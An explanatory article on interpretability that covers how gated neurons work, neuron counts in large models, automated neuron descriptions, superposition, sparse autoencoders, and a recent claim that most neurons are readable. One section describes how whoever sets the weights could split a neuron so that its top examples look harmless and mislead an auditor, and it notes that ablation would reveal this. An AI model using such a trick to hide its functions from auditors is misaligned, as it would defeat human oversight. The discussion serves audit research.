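# Understanding individual neurons in large networks, and whether automated descriptions make them usable by people

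## What is a neuron in a language model, and why are there too many to read by hand?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Because no programmer writes the rules the network follows, people have to find out what it computes to make those predictions, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. One of the field's oldest objects of study is the neuron, a small unit of computation that produces a single number. A large model contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

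No research group can study that many one at a time, so since 2023 researchers have used other language models to write a short, plain description of each neuron. How accurate and useful to people these descriptions are depends partly on whether single neurons have a readable meaning. Much of the field came to doubt that they do, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are readable.

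People want evidence at this level because testing a model from the outside covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, and because a right answer can come from a bad rule. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that knowing a network's mechanisms will let people predict its behavior in untested situations and monitor it for internal signs of danger. Engineers can also use neurons to try to repair a model. If a wrong answer traces back to a few neurons that respond to an irrelevant cue, an engineer can switch them off and see whether the answer improves. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had this use in mind when they described every neuron of one model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Auditing is a newer use, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons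 help an auditor find behaviors hidden in a fine-tuned model. Neurons are also already part of the model, whereas most other tools for this work need labeled examples or a second trained network.

### From text to the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector's length is fixed for a given model, at 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024.

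The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" three words earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the existing one, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

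Every part of the model communicates by adding to this one vector, so it helps to think in terms of directions. A direction is a vector of the same length, and its dot product with the residual stream (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) measures how far the stream points that way. The dot product is large and positive if the stream contains a lot of that direction, near zero if it contains little, and negative if the stream points the opposite way. A direction may stand for a concept, such as a provisional guess that the next token is "review". Gerstner and Schütze (2025) use that example in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, though they interpret directions as concepts only to aid intuition, and their method does not need this interpretation.

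### One neuron, step by step

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. In most recent models it consists of three weight vectors that training has fixed, here g (for gate), u (for up) and w (for write). Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a rescaling step that keeps its size under control. The neuron's activation on that token is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. That is all it does. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, but the reading is two dot products and the writing is an addition. The vector w never changes from one input to the next; only the multiple of it does.

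SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It returns nearly z when z is large and positive, and nearly zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. So the gate works as a soft switch. The neuron is on when g·x is well above zero and close to off when g·x is well below zero, whatever the value of u·x.

Suppose g·x = 3 and u·x = 2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so the neuron's activation is 2.86 × 2, or about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 × w to the residual stream. If the first entry of w is 0.1, the first entry of the stream rises by 0.57. If the gate g·x stays at 3 but u·x is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts 5.7 × w from the stream.

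| g·x | u·x | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | about 5.7 | adds a large multiple of w |
| 3 | −2 | about −5.7 | subtracts a large multiple of w |
| −3 | 2 | about −0.28 | subtracts a little of w |
| −3 | −2 | about 0.28 | adds a little of w |

Noam Shazeer introduced this design, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) as one of several gated replacements for the older MLP layer. It predicted text better than the ungated layers then in use, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families adopted it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). In GPT-2, which predates SwiGLU, each neuron has a single input vector and passes one dot product through GELU, a function that never goes below about −0.17. The neuron's activation can therefore be large only when it is positive, so a person who wanted to know what the neuron responded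 to could look at the largest positive values and ignore the rest.

With SwiGLU that shortcut fails. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and these two poles can respond to different things and have opposite effects on the output. Sometimes the poles are clearly related. Choi and colleagues show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model, whose most positive activations fall on text containing "eastern" and "east coast", and whose most negative fall on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. In other cases the more interesting behavior is at the negative pole. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same model that pushes the output toward the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.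 Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its contribution is −w, and someone who looked only at the positive pole would miss it.

There is also no deeper reason to treat the positive pole as the main one, since which pole counts as positive is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both u and w doesn't change a neuron's behavior, because the activation and the output vector both change sign and their product stays the same.

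Two poles are still a simplification, because each sign of the activation can arise in two ways. A positive activation may come from two positive dot products or from two negative ones. The double-negative case gave only 0.28 in the worked example, but the value grows as u·x becomes more negative. If g·x is −1.28, where SiLU is at its lowest, and u·x is −10, the activation is about 2.8. A later paper, *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), presents a tool that sorts each neuron's activations by all four sign combinations, and works through one neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's w vector points toward the word "again", and both of its input vectors point roughly away from "again". From the weights alone, Gerstner and Schütze expected mostly positive activations. Instead, 67.7% of the activations were negative, with a positive gate and a negative u·x, and these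 tended to come just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared in the double-negative case, 17.34% of the total, where the model already ranked "again" highly and the neuron raised it further. They could find no pattern in the strongest double-positive examples. A list of the largest positive activations can therefore miss the readable part of a neuron, though a single neuron chosen to demonstrate a tool does not show how common such cases are.

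The weights also give a rough idea of what neurons do. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's input vectors with its output vector in 12 open models. Some neurons, which they call enrichment neurons, write nearly the same direction they detect, strengthening a concept already present in the stream. Depletion neurons write the opposite direction and weaken the concept. Enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, and later layers tended toward depletion. Other neurons write something related to what they detect but not identical, such as a hypothetical neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". Comparing these vectors for every neuron at once takes little compute, but it only shows how a neuron's output relates to its input, not what either means.

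### How many there are

To find out by hand what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and collects the neuron's top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is strongest. The slow part is reading the passages, guessing what they have in common, and checking the guess against more text.

The number of neurons in an ordinary model is the number of layers times the width of each layer's MLP. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336, or 458,752. Both models are small by current standards.

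Many of the largest models are now mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small MLPs, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can therefore contain far more neurons than it uses on any one token.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is of this kind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives it 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the specifications in APXML's *Kimi K3*, the model has 93 layers. One is an ordinary layer with 33,792 neurons, and each of the other 92 has 896 experts to choose from plus two shared experts that run on every token. An expert has 3,072 neurons. If the shared experts are as wide as the rest, the total is

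92 × (896 + 2) × 3,072 + 33,792 = 253,830,144

or about 254 million neurons. The router picks 16 experts per layer, so about 5.1 million neurons compute anything at all on a given token, and how many of those make a difference to the output is a separate matter. The neurons also differ a little from the ones in the formula above. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a different gated activation function, SiTU-GLU, and notes that the experts under the router's control work on a compressed version of the residual stream, 3,584 numbers long instead of 7,168. Neither detail changes the count. Moonshot has since released the weights of a successor, and the model page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so its neuron count is probably similar.

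Assume that a person needs ten minutes per neuron and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Model | Neurons | Working years at ten minutes each | Pairs of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 307,200 | about 26 | about 47 billion |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | about 38 | about 105 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 253,830,144 | about 21,000 | about 32 quadrillion |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, but it can be compared with one measurement. Choi and colleagues had an expert annotator describe 100 randomly chosen neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a program that scored each attempt. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron, and covered only one pole of each. At that speed, describing both poles would take 7.2 minutes per neuron, or about 28 working years for the whole model.

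That work was also quick and covered only top-activating examples. A GLUScope page shows up to 256 text examples for one neuron, with 16 for each of four quantities (the gate value before and after SiLU, u·x, and the final activation) in each of the four sign combinations. Reading all 256 at five seconds each would take about 21 minutes. Gerstner and Schütze put only a few selected neurons on their website because, they say, no human could look at them all.

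In principle, 26 people could read every neuron in GPT-2 XL by hand in a year, but Kimi K3 would require 21,000 people.

### Why the count understates the work

Even if all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B had correct descriptions, a reader would still not know what the model does with them, because neurons act in combination. All the neurons in a layer add their vectors to the same residual stream, and later layers respond to the sum. If one neuron adds 5.7 × w and another, with the same output vector, has an activation of −5.7, the two cancel and neither affects the rest of the model. A reader with accurate descriptions of both could still get the output wrong. Neurons in different layers also interact, because what an early neuron adds becomes part of the x in a later neuron's formula and may open or close its gate.

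There is evidence that the combinations are systematic. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) breaks the activations of whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into small groups of neurons that are active together. Many groups matched concepts people recognize, and the same combinations of neurons recurred across related concepts. So a neuron may have a somewhat different role in a group than it has elsewhere, and a list of single neurons would not record the grouping.

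A model with n neurons has n(n−1)/2 pairs, which gives the last column of the table. GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models, has 47 billion pairs, and at one second per pair a person would need more than 6,500 working years to read them. Nobody would go through every pair, because the neurons in most pairs presumably never interact in a way that matters, and in a mixture-of-experts model many pairs are rarely active at the same time. But nobody knows in advance which pairs to skip. Pairs are also only the smallest groups, and a concept spread over ten neurons would not show up in any of them.

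A catalog of one model's neurons is little help with the next, and companies release new models every few months. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron's position in one model doesn't indicate what the neuron in the same position does in another. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it could do anything in a model trained separately. Fine-tuned versions of a model already studied are a partial exception, since Shone and Dunlap find that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. For these versions, a catalog of the original model is a reasonable place to start, though someone still has to check what changed.

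### Handing the reading to a model

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions of GPT-2's neurons because there were too many for people to read by hand. In this kind of work, the model under study is the subject model, and the model that writes about its neurons is the describer. A description is a short account in ordinary language of when a neuron fires or what it does. It can be as brief as "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines". Terms vary between papers. Bills and colleagues call the describer an "explainer" and its output an "explanation", while Choi and colleagues keep "explainer" but call the output a "description".

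When a model writes the descriptions, human reading time no longer limits how many neurons can be described. Choi and colleagues produced descriptions of the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Computing and model access cost them about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

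## Why can a single neuron be hard to interpret?

A person or a describer model usually starts from the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and assumes the neuron detects whatever those examples have in common. This is quick, but the conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

### The examples depend on the corpus

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT's last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers that can stand for a whole sentence, and they treated each position in the vector as a neuron. For each neuron they examined, they took the ten sentences in a collection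 that gave it the highest values.

A single neuron can seem to detect different things depending on which texts are used to study it. Neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about what a song means when it was studied on Quora questions. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most reported historical events and opened with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have written a clear and confident description that didn't fit the other two.

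To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a pattern in each group of ten sentences, without telling them which groups were random. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons, but in only 14% of the random groups, so most of the patterns were real. But a neuron's pattern often changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four. Annotators also found patterns for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers, so mixtures with no known function in BERT looked as meaningful as neurons.

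A neuron in BERT can seem to represent different things in different collections of text, probably because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to resemble each other. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies at the edge in each one. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value in 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs that the study checked. This happened in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, which is small but far above chance.

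The random-direction result is limited because it concerns the 768 positions of BERT's output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own. BERT's output vector has no such step, so random directions might do worse when compared with MLP neurons.

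A neuron's apparent meaning can change when more text from the same corpus is examined. Gurnee and colleagues studied an MLP neuron in the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. In a sample of 300 million tokens, the neuron fired on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens from the same corpus, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

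Checking several corpora helps, but the untested situations in which people most want to predict a model's behavior may not be in anybody's corpus.

### Weaker firings can look different

Twenty examples from 10 billion tokens are only one token in 500 million, so they can miss some of what a neuron responds to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) warn that many neurons appear to have one meaning at the top of their activation range but have several lower down. To address this, they divided the range from zero to the neuron's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each.

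Summary statistics don't necessarily reveal the problem either. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of academic papers. A classifier using only this neuron had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, above 0.95 out of 1. But less than half of the neuron's activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. The score was still high because the test compared paper titles with randomly chosen tokens, very few of which came from section titles.

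Weak activations seem to matter little, but a short list of top-activating examples still leaves out most of the strong ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the expert layers of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They place most of a neuron's influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range of values. This is a good reason not to worry about every faint activation. But for a neuron that runs on every token, 3% of a 10-billion-token corpus is 300 million activations, and a list of twenty examples includes only the most extreme of them.

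### What excites a neuron may not be what it does

Top-activating examples show when a neuron fires, but not what its output vector w does to the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap point out that the automated description of the "John" neuron, for example, covers only when it activates and never mentions John. Someone searching the catalog for neurons that affect the name would not find this neuron.

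We can see which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely by multiplying w by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, though this ignores whatever later layers do with the neuron's contribution. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on the punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalized tokens, such as "Finally" and "However", and lowered most lowercase ones, as one would expect before a new sentence. But they raised some lowercase tokens, such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests they also help write web addresses, where a name often follows a period.

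The examples also don't show how much a neuron matters. Researchers measure this by ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or another fixed value and seeing what changes. In the smallest Pythia model, which has about 12,000 neurons, ablating one neuron that responds to French raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. Ablating one such neuron in a model with about 524,000 neurons raised it by 0.2%, although the examples for both neurons would be French text.

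### Somebody who controls the weights can choose the examples

It is also possible to change a neuron's top-activating examples without changing anything the network does. Take a neuron with weights g, u and w, and replace it with two neurons that share the gate g. Neuron 1 reads u + v and writes w, while neuron 2 reads v and writes −w, where v can be any direction at all. Together they add

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x + v·x) × w − SiLU(g·x) × (v·x) × w = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × w

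to the residual stream, exactly what the original neuron added. If g·x = 3, u·x = 2 and v·x = 10, the two activations are about 34.3 and 28.6, and the difference is 5.7, the same as in the earlier example. The network's output is identical on every input.

Neuron 1's examples, however, are now mostly inputs that open the gate and have a large positive component along v, provided v is long enough. If someone chose a v that represents cooking, neuron 1 would look like a cooking neuron whatever the original neuron did.

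The trick uses up a spare neuron, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce it. It matters mainly for audits, where the party that set the weights may want the neurons to look harmless. An auditor who only read examples would miss it, but one who ablated neuron 1 alone would notice something odd, because neuron 2's large contribution would no longer cancel.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

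Even a careful reader with a broad corpus may find that a neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible feature common to cats and cars.

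Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which nobody can study individually.

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two neurons and needs to keep track of three things: Korean text, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and academic citations. It can let Korean text activate neuron 1, HTTP requests activate neuron 2, and citations activate both. If a₁ and a₂ are the two activations, later layers can recover the concepts with three formulas:

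- Korean = max(0, a₁ − a₂)
- HTTP = max(0, a₂ − a₁)
- Citation = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1)

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | Korean | HTTP | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Korean text in an HTTP request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scheme works as long as the concepts appear one at a time. The last row shows the interference when Korean text appears inside an HTTP request. Both neurons fire, and the later layers incorrectly detect a citation instead of the Korean text and the HTTP request.

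Whether representing the third concept helps the model depends on how often the mistake happens. If each concept occurs independently on one token in 1,000, then a million tokens contain about 1,000 citations, and Korean text coincides with an HTTP request about once, so the model can represent citations with about one mistake per million tokens. If each concept occurred on half of all tokens, the mistake would happen on a quarter of them, and the model would do better to ignore the third concept.

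A person reading neuron 1's top-activating examples would see a puzzling mixture of Korean text and citations. Neither neuron corresponds specifically to citations, although the model represents citations well.

Packing more concepts into the same neurons makes the concepts easier to confuse. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, in which "dog" and "heart" together may be read as "apple". Olah and colleagues note that a space of n dimensions can have only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more concepts than neurons, each interfering only slightly with the others. In later experiments on toy networks, Anthropic researchers found that training can produce this arrangement,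 called superposition, by itself when the useful concepts are rare in the data.

But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Four inputs, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next token. The network's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigns to the correct token.

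Suppose a network has one neuron with which to predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favor the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build networks without superposition, hoping the neurons would be readable, and gave up partly for this reason.

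### How the field came to distrust neurons

*Zoom In* describes most neurons as understandable, a belief its authors formed after thousands of hours of studying them. They traced how InceptionV1 builds a car detector from wheels at the bottom of a region and windows at the top. In the next layer, however, they found no equally pure car neuron. The car signal appeared to spread into a number of neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because the network had already formed a clean car neuron, they took this as a sign that the mixing was, in a sense, deliberate. This was a single circuit in an image model, and Cammarata, who helped find it, now says they misread it.

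Gurnee and colleagues used a method called sparse probing to study how neurons represent more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the activations of only k neurons. If a classifier works well with k = 1, one neuron may represent the concept, but if it takes several neurons, the concept may be in superposition.

The clearest evidence came from two-word phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that fired on the phrase and mostly not on other phrases containing just one of its words. Each neuron also fired on many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Phrases suit superposition well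 because only one two-token phrase can end at any position, so the neurons never have to represent two of them at once.

A model may need several neurons to represent something even when each neuron is easy to interpret. For example, it might represent a living female soccer player with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "soccer". The phrase neurons are more convincing evidence because the researchers looked at what else activated them.

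The same study also found neurons that seemed to have one meaning, mainly in the middle layers. One fired on the word "return" only in code written in the Go programming language. Gurnee and colleagues did not call such cases proven, since a rare second meaning could appear anywhere in billions of tokens. So the evidence suggested a difference between layers, with heavy mixing of meanings in the early ones, more than a general failure of neurons to have single meanings.

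*Towards Monosemanticity* reported the most discouraging result, from a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One annotator, a member of the team, scored how interpretable items were without knowing which were neurons, using examples from the whole activation range. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to a mixture of citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

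An automated test supported the same conclusion. Claude, Anthropic's language model, used a neuron's description to predict which tokens the neuron would make more likely. It was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, one person's scores on a tiny model are weak evidence about neurons in general, particularly since sharing neurons among features might be more necessary in a model with only 512 of them than in a large one.

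### Sparse autoencoders and their cost

If the concepts are there but don't line up with neurons, a researcher can try to recover them with a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE converts a layer's activations into a larger set of units and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from those units. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and high unit activity, which pushes the SAE to represent each input with only a few active units.

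The three formulas in the worked example could serve as the first half of a very small SAE, which would turn two mixed neurons into three units with one meaning each. The SAE would still incorrectly classify Korean text in an HTTP request as a citation, because both inputs produce the same two activations and no method could distinguish them using only those activations.

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 units on their 512-neuron layer. One unit responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. No neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way. The team searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic and found one, from a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English. The SAE's units had a median score of 12 on the annotator's scale.

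People who use an SAE are studying a second model that only approximates the first. To measure the gap, Bricken and colleagues put the SAE's rebuilt activations back into the language model. This preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A much larger SAE with 131,072 units preserved 94.5%, but it had 256 units for every neuron. Training an SAE also takes a lot of data and computation. They used 8 billion samples of activations for one small layer, and estimated that an SAE with 100 units per neuron for a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters.

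The units also depend on how many the researcher chooses to have. With 512 units, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three units each responded to some of the base64 text, and with 16,384, many more did. It isn't clear which of these sets of units, if any, the model uses.

A readable unit also doesn't prove that the model learned anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Bricken and colleagues had tested for this kind of problem by shuffling their model's weights and training another SAE. Many of its units responded to a single token, and the team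 could make little sense of the others, which suggests that the richer units in the original came from training. They also found that switching off units in the trained model changed its predictions in the expected way.

Even with an SAE, somebody still has to read the text that activates each unit to work out what the unit means. In this case, there were 4,096 units to interpret, compared with 512 neurons.

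## Are most neurons in modern models readable after all?

Cammarata thinks most neurons in modern models are readable, and that much of the field turned to SAEs because it misread a few famous examples. His essay, presented as a working hypothesis, begins with InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*. He blames the confusing neurons in its late layers on an architecture that overloaded those layers and on tools that gave a poor picture of them. He argues that later architectures unintentionally fixed most of these problems, so researchers can now study a network's own neurons without first training an SAE.

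### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron in *Zoom In* responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now reads it as a detector of V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese trade-press article about the essay, lists other things that excite it, including the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, suppress it.

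On this account, older tools hid the shape because of how they made their pictures. A program synthesized an image by repeatedly adjusting it to raise the neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so the network had strong features for animals, and the program could raise the activation a little further by adding whiskers and fur. Researchers who saw the whiskers concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's team constrained the synthesis to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron most.

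The fox and the flame are better evidence that the neuron responds to V shapes than the cat and the car are, since no one would expect a cat-and-car detector to respond to them. The cat legs fit less clearly, unless two legs count as an upside-down V. Showing the network plain V shapes, with no animal or vehicle, would be a fairly direct test.

*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a clean car signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team traced this circuit with automated agents and cut connections to see what changed. They concluded that the "dog" neurons detect a left-right symmetrical object facing the camera, a description that fits many cars as well as many dogs. Dogs appeared in the old pictures because the training images contained a surplus of them.

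If the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to recover it from their combined activity, but Cammarata writes that none does. He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second. This removes the standard example of superposition in a vision model, though it doesn't show how hard anyone looked for others.

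### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

This comparison is useful because the two networks have the same size and training data. If the old network mixed concepts because it had too few neurons for them, the new one should have mixed them too. However, part of the gain came from the tools. Leiphone reports that the original InceptionV1 also looks much more readable with the new methods. "Easy to interpret" is also a judgment, and it is easiest to trust when the judge doesn't know which network a neuron came from. The annotator in *Towards Monosemanticity* was blinded in a similar way.

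Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In the smaller ones, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. So a shortage of neurons seemed to make each neuron's category broader instead of producing mixtures of unrelated things.

A more extreme version of this test cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various circles.

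This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. The theory predicts that a network will mix unrelated concepts when they are rare, because the mixture then causes few mistakes. Curves are very common in photographs, so a layer that mixed two kinds of curve would often make mistakes. Superposition therefore also predicts that the ten neurons would not mix concepts. The 300-fold range is more relevant because it includes late layers, where the concepts are rarer. But an image classifier with 1,000 categories has far fewer rare concepts to represent than a language model.

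Leiphone also reports that features extracted with an SAE responded several times more broadly than the network's own neurons, and suggests that SAEs may have created the tangled features they appeared to reveal. This is hard to apply to language models in general, because in the 512-neuron model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the SAE had a unit for Arabic script, while no neuron responded to Arabic in a similar way.

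### Recursive generalization

Some neurons do respond to things that look unrelated, which Cammarata explains by a process he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron adds new responses close to the ones it already has, and these can lead to others. In his example, a neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

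Leiphone gives a longer chain from a vision model. A neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers extended to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. A person who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would not know why the same neuron responded to both.

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow a neuron to respond to several things, but they lead to different expectations.

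| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which things share a neuron | Mostly arbitrary, as long as they rarely occur together | Things linked by a chain of similarities |
| With fewer neurons | More unrelated things share each one | Each neuron covers a broader category |
| During training | A new response need not resemble the old ones | A new response appears next to an existing one |

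The last row most needs testing, because anyone can invent a chain of similarities after the fact. Rapeseed and broccoli are both plants, for example, and five steps would be enough to connect rapeseed to most things. A chain is convincing only if its links appear in the right order as the network trains. Cammarata says he has watched this happen. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they began responding to things similar to those they already detected. The idea dates from a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he worked on before he had watched any neurons develop.

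A good control would be to give the same judges pairs of responses from different neurons and count how often they still find a plausible chain.

Even if recursive generalization is the right explanation, it doesn't make the finished neuron easy to read. Someone who has only the final model sees a neuron that fires on "iy" and on "do it yourself", and the step that connected them may have become too weak to notice. But the explanation does give a reason to keep looking. An arbitrary grouping could at best be described with a list, but if the grouping followed a chain, a short description might cover all of it, and someone who found two of the links could guess where to search for a third.

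### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron twice, once for each pole.

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The figure was far lower in 2023, when about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in the project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. The models, the tools and the measure have all changed since then, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from cleaner neurons.

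The percentage is also a little higher for poles than for neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of neurons would have one main job on both sides. Even a few percent of a large model is many poles. Cammarata reports similar results for models as big as Kimi K3, which has about 254 million neurons and so about 508 million poles. If 2–4% of those are unexplained, that leaves 10 to 20 million.

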